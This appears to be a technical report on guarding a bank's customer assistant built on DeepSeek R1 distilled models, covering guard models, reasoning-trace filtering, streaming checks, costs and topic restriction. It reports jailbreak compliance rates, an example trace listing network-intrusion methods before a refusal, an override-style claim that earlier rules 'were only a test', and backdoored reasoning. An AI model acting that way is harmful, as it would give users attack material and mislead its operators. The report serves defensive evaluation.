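Harmful text doesn't always contain a word that marks it as harmful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gives the example of a statement that public schools should exclude disabled children. It contains no slur or profanity for a word list to match, and one of the general-purpose models Hu tested as moderators let it through. Users can also misspell words or use slang that isn't on the list.

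Another gap in the list is that DeepSeek's system applies it to the user's message, so a customer's innocent question won't trigger a review even if the model gives a harmful answer. An instruction hidden in a payment reference could also escape review, since the customer didn't type it. Benchmark questions usually name their dangerous subject openly, so the list probably flags a larger share of them than of carefully worded requests.

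Reviewing every conversation closes these gaps but costs more. If the list flags one conversation in twenty, full review requires twenty times as many calls to V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Smaller guard models make full review more practical. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports that checking a text against a custom policy takes an average of 33 milliseconds when handling one request at a time, a delay customers would hardly notice.

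An operator can also use a small guard to choose what a larger model or a person reviews. In a study of tweets, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), the 3.2% of posts with the highest scores included about half of the hateful ones. Reviewing only those posts would take little work but miss the other half. The operator can send more posts to review by lowering the cutoff, which a word list doesn't allow. Full automation did badly in this study because no cutoff gave both few false alarms and few misses.

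Another option is to review the decisions in which the guard is least confident. Hu simulated this by removing the least confident half of each model's decisions. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the error rate fell from 17.3% on the full set to 8.4% on the remaining half. For OLMo-2-7B, the error rate on the remaining half was still 24.7%. This method works only if the guard is unsure when it is wrong, which the operator has to test.

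### From R1 to its distilled students

DeepSeek's results may not carry over to the distilled models, even if an operator copies its moderation system exactly. The word list would flag the same messages, but the models would respond to them differently. In Wang and colleagues' English tests, the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model responded unsafely to 44% of harmful prompts. If moderation removed two thirds of those responses, as it did for R1, the rate would fall to about 15%. This is a rough guess, because DeepSeek's tests used different prompts and judges.

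The filter might add less against jailbreaks for the 8-billion-parameter student than it did for R1, because it may have fewer successful attacks to stop. R1 complied with 85.9% of DeepSeek's jailbreak templates, while the student responded unsafely to 47% of a different set of jailbreaks. The student may also write vaguer or less accurate answers, which could be harder for a reviewer to judge.

Reviewing an answer with V3 could also cost the bank more than generating it, because V3 is more than 80 times the size of the small Llama student. The student could do the reviewing instead. When Hu tested the same student as a moderator on about 1,400 items, it flagged 16.5% of harmless items and missed 20.8% of harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct missed only 7.7% of harmful items but flagged 84.8% of harmless ones, which makes it useless as a filter.

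The student refuses harmful requests less often than the instruction-tuned model but is much better at telling harmful from harmless text. Hu let it reason before giving each verdict, which probably helped but would slow down the check. A model that has complied with a jailbreak may also judge its own answer poorly, so the bank should test how well the student judges answers it gave to jailbreak prompts.

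### Misses and false alarms in current guards

Guard models make different mistakes. Shen and colleagues ran twelve existing guards on six sets of prompts. The table shows five of the guards.

| Guard | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 47.4% | 8.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 37.1% | 7.2% |
| Aegis 2.0 8B (Nvidia) | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 6.6% | 18.4% |
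| WildGuard 7B | 5.6% | 20.4% |

The guards that missed fewer harmful items generally blocked more harmless ones. The exception is ShieldGemma, which did worse than Llama Guard 3 on both measures. Hu found that ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items, compared with 34.5% for Llama Guard 3, and notes that ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm.

Whether WildGuard's extra catches are worth its extra false alarms depends on the traffic. Hu uses this formula for the cost of a filter's mistakes:

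cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of prompts that are harmful, and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. If 10 of the bank's 10,000 prompts were harmful, WildGuard would catch about three more of them than Llama Guard 3 but block about 1,300 more harmless prompts. It would be the better choice only if one miss were at least as bad as roughly 420 false alarms. If 10% of prompts were harmful, as they might be on a site that attracts abuse, that threshold would fall to about 4. The real gap in false alarms would probably be smaller, because the tests include XSTest's deliberately borderline questions.

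Newer guards can reduce false alarms without missing more harm. In *Exstill* (November 2026), a new guard with 4 billion parameters flagged 9.8% of harmless items, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The new guard was within a point of the larger Qwen3Guard at detecting harm and flagged less than half as many harmless items. The new guard's developers ran the comparison, so a bank should repeat it on its own messages.

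*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* reports few false alarms on diagrams and exam questions but more on images of documents, which can look like private data. A bank whose customers upload statements would often see these false alarms.

### Written rules and other languages

The benefit of a guard that reads a policy is clearest when the rules are unusual. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) took rules from 17 regulatory sources and wrote test items in 13 language settings, without machine translation. The plain prompts break a rule openly, while the disguised prompts phrase the same request as a professional or official inquiry. The answers are borderline cases that avoid openly malicious wording.

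Each cell below gives recall first and the false positive rate second.

| Guard | Given the relevant rule? | Plain prompts | Disguised prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Yes | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% | 44% / 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | No | 67% / 22% | 21% / 2% | 24% / 17% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | No | 59% / 16% | 14% / 0% | 9% / 0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 44% / 6% | 4% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
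| Llama Guard 4 12B | No | 30% / 4% | 16% / 1% | 3% / 13% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | No | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% |

The comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard because it received the exact rule that each item might break, whereas a deployed guard would have to find the right rule in a longer policy. Some rules also concern how companies develop and deploy AI, which the other guards' categories don't cover. Many of those guards' misses therefore reflect missing categories as much as poor judgement.

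On six older multilingual benchmarks, gpt-oss-safeguard did not have this advantage. Its F1 averaged 0.71, against 0.77 for PolyGuard-Qwen. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful). A guard with fixed categories may therefore be enough for hate or violence, while a bank with its own conduct rules has more reason to use one that takes those rules as input.

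Of the five guards without the rule, four caught far fewer prompts disguised in professional wording than plain ones. The fifth, OpenAI's, caught almost none of either. This matters for the bank in particular, because a fraudster who writes like a compliance officer could get past a filter that stops the same request in blunt language.

The language of the prompt can affect a filter's results just as much. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports tests on culturally specific prompts that annotators had translated from English into Southeast Asian languages. OpenAI's moderation service had an average F1 of 2.4 out of 100, with almost no false alarms. Google's Model Armor reached 27.0 and flagged 17.6% of harmless prompts. SEA-Guard-8B, a guard built for the region, reached 47.0 but flagged 47.5% of harmless prompts, far too many for a customer service assistant.

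DeepSeek's system held up better across languages. DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages and gave 5 points for a safe response, 4 for a rejection and none for an unsafe one. With the system, R1's score rose from 74.2% to 85.9% of the maximum. The same scoring applied to the Chinese and English results gives a rise from 73.7% to 86.0%, so the average benefit was about the same. That is surprising for a system that starts with a word list, and DeepSeek doesn't explain how the list handles other languages. The system could still fail in a few of the 50 languages without lowering the average much.

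### Bedrock's Classic and Standard tiers

AWS added the Standard tier in June 2025, mainly to improve detection and support more languages. The table draws on AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* and *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025).

| Feature | Classic | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English, French and Spanish | About 60 |
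| Harmful text in code comments, names and strings | No specific support | Supported |
| Misspelt or manipulated text | Basic detection | Stronger detection |
| Length of a denied topic's definition | 200 characters | 1,000 characters |
| Where the check runs | The guardrail's own region | Possibly another region in the same geography |
| Speed | Faster | Slightly slower |

In AWS's own tests, Standard improved recall on harmful content by more than 15% and balanced accuracy by more than 7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless items that pass. If both gains are in percentage points, Standard caught more harmful content with little change in the false positive rate. For prompt attacks, recall improved by 30% and balanced accuracy by 16%, which on the same assumption would mean slightly fewer false positives as well.

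AWS also reports more than 78% recall and more than 88% balanced accuracy across the 14 most common languages. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 2%, but Standard may still miss around one harmful item in five. The announcement doesn't describe the test data or give a result for each language, so a bank can't tell whether the filter works equally well for all its customers.

AWS's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro* calls Standard the better choice for most uses, and its figures support that. AWS left existing guardrails on Classic, so operators have to switch them themselves. They must also opt in to processing in other regions, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) explains. A bank that has to keep data in a single region may be unable to opt in, and its guardrail would then not officially support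 Polish.

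## Should filters read the model's reasoning as well as its answer?

Filters should read the reasoning trace if users can see it, because traces contain harmful material more often than final answers do. If the application hides the trace, checking only the prompt and answer removes most of the risk at about a fifth of the cost. On Bedrock, the format of the returned trace seems to determine whether a guardrail reads it, and AWS doesn't appear to document that format for imported models.

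### Unsafe traces before safe answers

When Zhou and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 with its student, they also judged the reasoning traces separately. They gave GPT-4o the text between the reasoning markers, with the same instructions they used for answers. The table shows the percentage that GPT-4o judged safe.

| Test | 70B student, answer | 70B student, trace | R1, answer | R1, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
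| AirBench | 46.0 | 40.4 | 51.6 | 48.5 |
| MITRE | 22.3 | 20.2 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Code interpreter | 43.2 | 35.0 | 49.6 | 38.9 |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 28.7 | 15.3 | 33.2 | 18.9 |

The traces were less safe than the answers in all eight comparisons. On MITRE, the student's traces were unsafe for only eight more prompts than its answers, but on the jailbreak test the gap was over 13 percentage points for both models. The student therefore wrote an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer for at least 13.4% of the jailbreaks, which is nearly half of those it answered safely. An answer filter has nothing to block in those cases, but anyone who reads the trace still receives the harmful text.

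The student's 28.7% differs slightly from the 25.4% implied by the attack success rate that Zhou and colleagues give elsewhere for the same test, and they don't explain the difference. But DeepSeek's HarmBench scores for R1 also fall when the judge reads the trace as well as the answer.

In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a user asks for ways to break into the United Nations' networks. The model starts its trace by listing phishing emails and compromising an outside supplier, with the SolarWinds attack as a precedent. It then writes that this is illegal and unethical, and answers with a one-line refusal. In another example, a user wants to get reworded articles past plagiarism checkers. The model identifies the problem early in its trace, lists legitimate ways to paraphrase, and answers with a guide to honest citation.

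The second trace is much less worrying than the first, and even the first contains little that isn't widely known. Zhou and colleagues counted a text as safe only if it contained no information that helped with the request, so a passing mention of a technique could make a long trace unsafe. The gap is real, but many of the cases behind it are probably mild.

A warning in the trace doesn't guarantee a safe answer either. In the jailbreak tests, R1's trace sometimes included a warning about the danger, but its answer complied anyway. In other cases, the disguise in the prompt led R1 to treat the request as acceptable. A filter therefore can't treat a trace as safe just because it contains the words "this is illegal".

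### What the guardrail receives

According to AWS, guardrails cover model responses "excluding reasoning content blocks". These blocks are separate fields that hold the model's reasoning trace, and only some Bedrock operations return them.

AWS's *DeepSeek models* describes two response formats for the R1 in Bedrock's catalogue. Through Converse, R1 returns a list with the answer and the reasoning as separate items, so the guardrail probably skips the reasoning. Through InvokeModel, R1 returns a single piece of text with no separate reasoning block to exclude, so the guardrail probably checks the reasoning along with the answer. A developer who switches from one operation to the other could change what the guardrail checks without changing its settings.

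The best clue that imported distilled models return their reasoning as ordinary text comes from AWS's sample software *bedrock-deepseek*. It connects a chat application to a deployed DeepSeek model and turns the text between "think" tags into block quotes, which it would only need to do if the reasoning arrived that way.

| Call | How the trace arrives | What the guardrail probably checks |
|---|---|---|
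| Catalogue R1, InvokeModel | No separate block | Trace and answer |
| Catalogue R1, Converse | Separate block | Answer only |
| Imported student, InvokeModel | Probably as text between tags | Trace and answer |
| Imported Llama student, Converse | Unclear | Unclear |
| Imported student, OpenAI-style chat format | Unclear | Unclear |

The four Qwen students probably can't use Converse at all, since they start from Qwen2.5 and AWS rules out Converse for imported Qwen2.5 models.

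The bank can check in a few minutes whether guardrails in its own application read the student's trace. It creates a test guardrail that blocks the word "Paris", using Bedrock's free word filter, which blocks exact matches. It then asks the student for the first letter of the French capital and tells it to reply with only that letter. The student will almost certainly write "Paris" in its trace, but its answer should be "P".

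The guardrail reads the trace if it blocks the response, and doesn't if the response comes back with "Paris" in the trace. The bank should repeat the question a few times, because the student may occasionally put the word in its answer, and run the test on every operation its application uses, with streaming on and off. The bank can also check its bill. AWS charges for the text a guardrail evaluates, so if a long trace adds nothing to the charge, the guardrail probably didn't read it.

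If the guardrail skips the trace, the application can still send the trace to ApplyGuardrail as a separate piece of text.

An application that hides the reasoning trace has to find where it ends. AWS's InvokeModel example for R1 puts the opening marker at the end of the prompt, so the response starts inside the reasoning and contains only the closing marker. Code that deletes everything between a pair of markers would find no pair and show the customer the whole trace. It is safer to delete everything up to and including the closing marker.

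Sometimes the model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, so the response has no closing marker. AWS's example allows 512 tokens, about a tenth of the average length of DeepSeek's training samples. The application should treat such a response as unfinished and show none of it.

The field to search also varies by model. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Imported Models*, a guide to software that gives many models a common interface, notes that imported Qwen2 models return their output in the "text" field and Qwen3 models in "generation". A bank that changes models should retest its trace removal too.

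### Show it, hide it, delete it or log it

| Choice | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Show the trace and filter it | Users, from harmful text in the trace or the answer | Charges for the full trace, and false alarms that can block a good answer |
| Hide the trace | Users, from harmful traces, and the operator's private instructions | Users can't follow the reasoning, and the guardrail may still read and bill for it |
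| Delete the trace, then filter the answer | The same as hiding it, with no false alarms from the trace | Extra code, a separate filter call and no record of the reasoning |
| Filter the trace and only log the result | Future users, by helping the operator find misuse and missed answers | Charges, storage of sensitive text and staff time |

Showing the trace makes sense when users need to check the reasoning, as engineers might with an internal coding tool, but a bank's customers rarely need to. A trace can repeat parts of the system prompt, or account details that the answer properly leaves out.

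The main drawback of blocking on the trace is false alarms. When the worried pensioner asks how scammers obtain security codes, the student might list the usual tricks in its trace, then write a helpful answer that explains only the warning signs. A misconduct filter that reads the trace could block the whole response because of that list. The customer loses little if the answer was going to be a refusal anyway, but here they would lose advice that might have prevented a fraud.

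Long traces also give a filter more chances to be wrong. If a guard judged text in pieces of 1,000 characters and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless pieces, independently each time, it would block about 1% of harmless two-piece answers and nearly 6% of harmless twelve-piece traces.

Hiding the trace on screen doesn't prevent these false alarms, because the guardrail may check the full response before the application hides it. To avoid them, the application has to call the model without an output check, delete the trace, and send the answer to ApplyGuardrail. A compulsory guardrail prevents this because it checks every response as the model returns it. A bank with such a guardrail would have to relax its output filters for this one application or accept the false alarms.

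InvokeGuardrailChecks suits the log-only option because it returns scores and never blocks. If a trace scores high but its answer looked harmless, the customer may be repeatedly probing the assistant, or the answer filter may have missed a harmful answer. The logs will contain the model's worst text and customers' private data, so the bank should restrict access to them and delete them on a schedule.

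Jinno (2026), in *[Update] InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!*, tested a few sentences with the API. "People like you do not deserve respect" scored 0.6 for insults in English and 0.2 in Japanese, and four of the five Japanese sentences scored lower than their English versions. A distilled model that reasons in one language and answers in another might therefore need different thresholds for the two parts. All of Jinno's scores were multiples of 0.2, and if that holds generally, thresholds of 0.3 and 0.35 would behave identically.

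The API has no check for denied topics. To log traces that include investment advice, the bank would need ApplyGuardrail or a guard model that takes a written policy as input.

### When text arrives before the check ends

Many chat applications stream responses, displaying the text while the model is still writing. A reasoning model writes its trace first, so a user who can see the trace may read thousands of tokens before the answer begins.

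AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways Bedrock can filter a stream. In synchronous mode, the default, the guardrail checks one or more chunks of text before releasing them, which delays the text slightly. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends each chunk immediately and checks it in the background. Once the guardrail finds a problem, it blocks later chunks, but the user already has the earlier ones. Asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information, such as account numbers.

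This matters more for traces. In the United Nations example, the attack techniques come first and the refusal last, so in asynchronous mode the techniques could appear on the screen before the check finishes. Synchronous mode should block them, but a filter that checks only the early chunks can't take the later refusal into account. It would also block the pensioner's harmless conversation if the list of tricks came before the warning signs.

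Other products face the same tradeoff. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, part of the guide to its NeMo Guardrails software, gives an example with 200-token chunks and 50 tokens of context. With those settings, a 3,000-token trace would need at least 15 checks. With so little context, a check late in the trace could not connect an instruction to a purpose the model stated at the start.

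If the application hides the trace, asynchronous mode has little benefit. At 50 tokens a second, the customer already waits a minute for a 3,000-token trace to finish, so another short delay to check the answer will hardly matter. The bank should therefore keep the synchronous default and stream only the answer.

**Guards that check every token.** Most open guard models check a response after it is complete. Alibaba built Stream Qwen3Guard to check it during generation (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The application sends the user's prompt to the main model and the guard at the same time. One part of the guard classifies the prompt, and the application decides whether to continue. The main model then passes each new token to another part of the guard, which labels it safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. The application can stop the response at the first unsafe token instead of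 waiting for a chunk to fill.

A guard that acts quickly risks false alarms. In its comparison of streaming guards, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a text as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. Under that rule, a guard with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly flagging each token would stop 0.3% of harmless 300-token answers, and just over 3% of harmless outputs whose trace and answer total 3,300 tokens. An application could require several flagged tokens in a row before stopping the output, but this would let a little more text through.

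The comparison also includes SCM, a guard that typically reads the main model's internal activations while that model writes. A bank could use such a guard on its own servers, but not with a student model on Bedrock, because InvokeModel returns only text. Stream Qwen3Guard needs only the text, though the bank would have to run it alongside its application.

### Guards trained on reasoning traces

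An ordinary guard is trained on prompts and finished answers, which look quite different from a reasoning trace with its false starts and revisions. *ReasoningShield* (2025) tests whether training on traces helps by comparing its guard with GuardReasoner, which writes out its own reasoning before giving a verdict but was not trained specifically on other models' traces. Both guards start from the same Llama 3.2 models and go through similar training stages, so the comparison is fairly clean.

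The table gives F1 scores in percent, grouped by the source of the questions that produced the traces.

| Source of questions | GuardReasoner 1B | ReasoningShield 1B | GuardReasoner 3B | ReasoningShield 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | 73.6 | 91.2 | 73.8 | 92.2 |
| SALAD | 82.9 | 87.4 | 82.8 | 90.6 |
| BeaverTails | 77.9 | 84.3 | 80.1 | 86.3 |
| JailbreakBench | 80.2 | 86.9 | 83.2 | 89.1 |
| Average | 78.7 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 89.6 |

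Training a guard on reasoning traces helped far more than tripling its size. The smaller ReasoningShield beat the larger GuardReasoner on all four test sets, by an average of 7.5 points. ReasoningShield's developers ran the comparison, and more than half of the lead comes from the first set. Still, an operator who wants to filter traces has good reason to try a guard made for that purpose before a general one.

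An F1 of 89.6% is too low for automatic blocking. The false positive rate can't be calculated from F1 alone, but suppose half the test traces were harmful and the guard's recall equalled its precision. The guard would then flag about 10% of harmless traces. In 10,000 conversations, 10 of them harmful, it would catch nine of the harmful ones and wrongly flag roughly 1,000 others. It is more useful for choosing which traces a person or a larger model should review.

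*TraceGuard* (2026) aims instead to catch backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model reason its way to a wrong conclusion. Its verifier, a model with 4 billion parameters, checks step by step whether each claim in a trace follows from the evidence before it. An operator who downloads a distilled model from an unfamiliar source might worry about backdoors, and an ordinary content filter would miss them because the text can be polite.

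The 4-billion-parameter verifier matched or beat much larger models that lacked its training. However, it can only check the written trace, so it can't detect when a model omits or misrepresents part of its computation. Any filter on traces has the same limit, so the answer still needs checking even when the trace looks clean.

### The price of a 3,000-token trace

Suppose a customer sends the bank's assistant a 200-character question, and the student writes a 3,000-token trace and a 300-token answer. At about four characters per token, the trace has about 12,000 characters and the answer about 1,200.

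Bedrock charges for guardrails by the text unit, which holds up to 1,000 characters. The question takes one unit, the answer two and the trace twelve. AWS's August 2026 price list, *Amazon Bedrock*, gives a price of $0.15 per 1,000 units each for content filters and denied topics, and $0.07 for scoring harmful content with InvokeGuardrailChecks. AWS also hosts OpenAI's policy-reading guard, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, which costs $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens in its US regions.

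| What the bank checks | Cost per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| Question and answer, with content filter and denied topics | $9.00 |
| Question, trace and answer, with the same filters | $45.00 |
| Question and answer as in the first row, plus content scores for the trace | $17.40 |
| Question and answer as in the first row, plus gpt-oss-safeguard on the trace | $12.40 |

The last row assumes a 1,000-token policy and 300 tokens of guard output per trace. Even with three times as much output, the guard would cost less than scoring the trace with InvokeGuardrailChecks. The guard also accepts the bank's own rule on investment advice.

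The extra $36 for full filtering could be large relative to what the bank pays to run the model. An imported 8-billion-parameter Llama model costs $6.86 an hour per copy at the listed price. AWS's worked example on the same page gives a higher figure, which appears to use an older price. If one copy could handle 1,000 such conversations an hour, filtering the question and answer would cost $0.90 an hour. Filtering the trace as well would raise that to $4.50, an increase equal to about half the cost of running the model.

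The bank could instead score one trace in ten, chosen at random, for $0.84 per 10,000 conversations. That would show how often traces turn harmful, though it would miss most individual cases.

Splitting the trace into small pieces can cost much more. If the application sent it to ApplyGuardrail 50 tokens at a time, each piece of about 200 characters would use a whole text unit, and the trace would cost 60 units instead of 12. Pieces just under 1,000 characters avoid most of this waste and give the filter more context.

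An attacker can also raise the bill by making the model think for longer. *TraceGuard* excludes these attacks because repetitive reasoning can still be logically valid. A token limit is a simple defence. AWS recommends at most 8,192 tokens for R1 because quality falls beyond that, and the same limit on the student would keep the cost of running both filters on a response to about a cent.

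## How can a deployment be kept to its permitted topics?

Bedrock's denied topics can block subjects that an operator names in advance, but they can't limit an assistant to one subject. Limiting it to one subject requires a filter that compares each message with a description of the assistant's job. Instructions in the prompt help, but open-weight models fail to follow them too often for an operator to rely on them alone.

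Limits on topics differ from limits on harm, as four messages to the bank's assistant show.

| Customer's message | Harmful? | On the bank's list of blocked subjects? | About banking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I dispute a card payment? | No | No | Yes |
| Should I buy gold? | No | Yes | Partly |
| Write a Python script that sorts my photos | No | No | No |
| Write a text that gets people to send me their security codes | Yes | No | Partly |

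A content filter should stop only the last message. The Python script would be harmless, but the bank would be paying for a user's programming help. Off-topic answers can also create legal risk, for example when an assistant built for something else gives medical advice. Barking Iguana's *Configuring Bedrock Guardrails for PII, Topics, and Grounding* describes a shop-software chatbot that passed its safety tests, then gave a polite but unreliable two-paragraph comparison of its maker's billing with a competitor's.

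### Writing a denied topic

A denied topic has a name, a definition and up to five optional sample phrases of at most 100 characters each, according to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*. A guardrail can have up to 30 topics, with definitions of up to 200 characters in the Classic tier and 1,000 in Standard.

AWS also gives the example of a bank that wants to avoid investment advice. It defines investment advice as "inquiries, guidance, or recommendations about the management or allocation of funds" to generate returns or meet financial objectives. That definition is too broad for most banks, because it also covers a customer asking which savings account pays more interest.

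A narrower definition still fits the Classic tier: "Questions seeking, or statements giving, an opinion on which shares, bonds, funds or other investments to buy, sell or hold, or when to do so." It covers both questions and statements because Bedrock checks prompts and responses against the same definition.

The definition "Block everything except banking questions, such as how to dispute a payment" would break three of AWS's rules, because it gives an instruction, defines the topic by an exception and includes an example. AWS also advises against using denied topics to catch names, such as a competitor's, and recommends word filters instead.

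Even the good definition leaves difficult cases.

| Borderline prompt | What the bank wants | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What is an index fund? | A short explanation | The filter blocks the question because it mentions a fund |
| I won't need this $10,000 for five years. Is a savings account the best place for it? | An answer about savings accounts | The filter blocks a question about the bank's own product, or the model recommends a fund |
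| My uncle says gold always goes up. Is he right? | The blocked message | The filter misses it because the customer never mentions buying |

The third prompt would make a good sample phrase. For the second, the bank can set the filter to detect the topic in prompts without blocking it, but to block it in responses. The customer can then get an answer about savings accounts, and Bedrock should block the response only if the model recommends an investment.

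### Why denied topics can't express "only banking"

With denied topics T₁ to Tₙ, the guardrail blocks text that belongs to any of them:

blocked = T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ, where n ≤ 30

To allow only banking, a bank would have to block every other subject, and no list of 30 subjects covers that. The bank could list programming, cooking and homework, but the next customer might ask for a wedding speech. Very broad topics could also block questions the bank wants to allow. "Legal questions", for example, would include a customer's rights in a card dispute.

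AWS says operators must not use negative definitions such as "All contents except medical information", though one would restrict a deployment to its permitted topics in a single line. AWS doesn't explain the rule. The filter probably judges how well a text fits a described theme, and a negative definition doesn't describe one.

### Relying on instructions

An alternative is to tell the model what it may discuss. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 assistants, including one for a bank. Each had a system prompt with permitted and forbidden behaviour, rules for resisting injections, a fallback response and examples.

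Each assistant received 50 permitted questions and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. It also received versions of the exam questions that a Llama model had reworded to look as if they belonged to the assistant's subject. The table gives the English results in percent.

| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
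| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.5 | 56.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 87.5 | 99.0 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 98.3 | 47.7 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (API-only) | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |

Few bank customers will paste in exam questions, so these results aren't estimates of failures in ordinary use. But the Llama results are poor even when the questions aren't disguised, and DeepSeek trained its largest distilled model from Llama 3.3 70B. The table doesn't include any of DeepSeek's distilled models.

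Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more likely to accept off-topic requests, but their evidence is mixed. Of the seven Qwen3 models they tested with reasoning on and off, five refused fewer undisguised off-topic questions with it on, while the 4- and 30-billion-parameter models refused many more. On disguised questions, turning reasoning on raised the average refusal rate across the seven from 16.6% to 23.1%, mainly because of those two models.

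Answering one off-topic question can make a model more likely to answer others. As an HR assistant, Llama 3.3 70B refused 99.6% of undisguised off-topic questions in a fresh conversation, but only 53.0% just after it had answered a disguised one. If a filter flags an exchange, the application can reduce this risk by deleting it from the conversation history before the next turn.

A reminder after the user's message can help a lot. When a sentence told Llama 3.3 70B to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt, the model refused 98.4% of undisguised questions and 85.4% of disguised ones, and still accepted 98.3% of permitted questions. But the same sentence cut Gemma 3 27B's acceptance of permitted questions from 73.7% to 37.1%. The reminder also resembles a prompt injection, so a bank using Bedrock should keep it outside the input tags.

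The model card for *DeepSeek-R1* recommends that users of the R1 series avoid a system prompt and put all instructions in the user's turn. NVIDIA's *deepseek r1 distill llama 8b* repeats this advice for the small Llama student. DeepSeek presents the advice as a way to get the expected performance, but it also weakens topic control. The bank's rules and the customer's message end up in the same turn, and no built-in marker gives the rules more authority than a customer's claim that "the rules above were only a test".

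The advice changed with R1-0528, the May 2025 version of R1, which, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek r1 0528*, supports system prompts. That change applies to the full model, so a bank that imports the newer Qwen3-based distilled model should test its rules in both the system prompt and the user prompt.

**Training on dialogues.** An operator can also train a model to stay on topic. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) describes adding conversations designed for this purpose to the training data of a 15-billion-parameter model. The model's score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, rose from 7.26 to 7.42 out of 10, although its writing and extraction scores fell slightly. The training therefore did little harm to the model's general ability, but MT-Bench doesn't measure how well a model keeps to its topic. A bank could train its student model this way before importing it, then check its reasoning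 and refusals again.

### Off-topic classifiers

An off-topic classifier takes a description of the assistant's job and the customer's message, and scores how likely the message is to fall outside that job. This makes a restriction such as "only banking" easy to express. Chua, Chan and Khoo built two such classifiers at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, 2024).

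GPT-4o wrote more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of them off-topic, so that a filter could be ready before an application had any users. Of the two classifiers, the cross-encoder processes the system prompt and user message together, while the bi-encoder converts each into numbers separately and then compares the numbers. The table shows results on 17,201 pairs.

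| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | 99% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini as a classifier | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to refuse off-topic requests | 94% | 97% |
| Closest match among six examples | 94% | 63% |
| Simple text similarity | 97% | 42% |

Because half the pairs were off-topic, the bi-encoder's scores imply a false positive rate of about 1%. If 500 of the bank's 10,000 messages were off-topic, the bi-encoder would catch 475 of them and block about 90 legitimate questions. Each check takes about 0.03 seconds on a modest graphics card.

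Real messages may be much harder to classify than synthetic ones. *Fence* (2026) reports a test on 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic real queries. A 1-billion-parameter classifier trained for the application reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.66, while GPT-5.2 reached 0.45.

Accuracy is misleading here. Without the training, the same small model had the highest accuracy in the test, 77%, but a macro F1 of 0.44. A filter that let every message through would get the same scores, so the untrained model probably caught almost nothing. The test is small and covers one application, but it gives the bank a good reason to retrain any ready-made classifier on its own customers' messages.

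An off-topic filter can also catch many harmful requests, since most have nothing to do with a narrow assistant's job. Chua and colleagues paired HarmBench prompts with randomly chosen system prompts, and the bi-encoder flagged 99% of them as off-topic. The cross-encoder flagged 83%, despite its better scores on topic detection. These results are weak evidence about bank fraud, because a scam script that imitates the bank's own messages may seem on-topic for a banking assistant.

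*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a gate that needs only examples of permitted messages. It relies on the model's internal activations, which Bedrock's InvokeModel doesn't return. The paper also warns that such gates may wrongly reject some groups of users more than others. A bank could check any off-topic filter for this by comparing false-alarm rates across its customers' languages.

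### Guards that take a written policy

A guard model that takes the operator's rules as input can block listed topics or limit an assistant to one subject. The bank's policy might be: "Discuss only the bank's accounts, cards, payments and loans. Explain investment terms if asked, but never recommend an investment." The operator can write exceptions into this policy as ordinary sentences, whereas AWS rules them out in denied topics.

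In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One trained guards for this purpose. They tested the guards on 543 conversations, with a median of ten rules per policy. The project's rules range from "Do not discuss religion" to limits on discounts and returns.

| Guard | F1 on custom policies |
|---|---|
| DynaGuard 8B | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.1% |
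| DynaGuard 1.7B | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, before DynaGuard training | 60.7% |
| WildGuard | 20.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1% |

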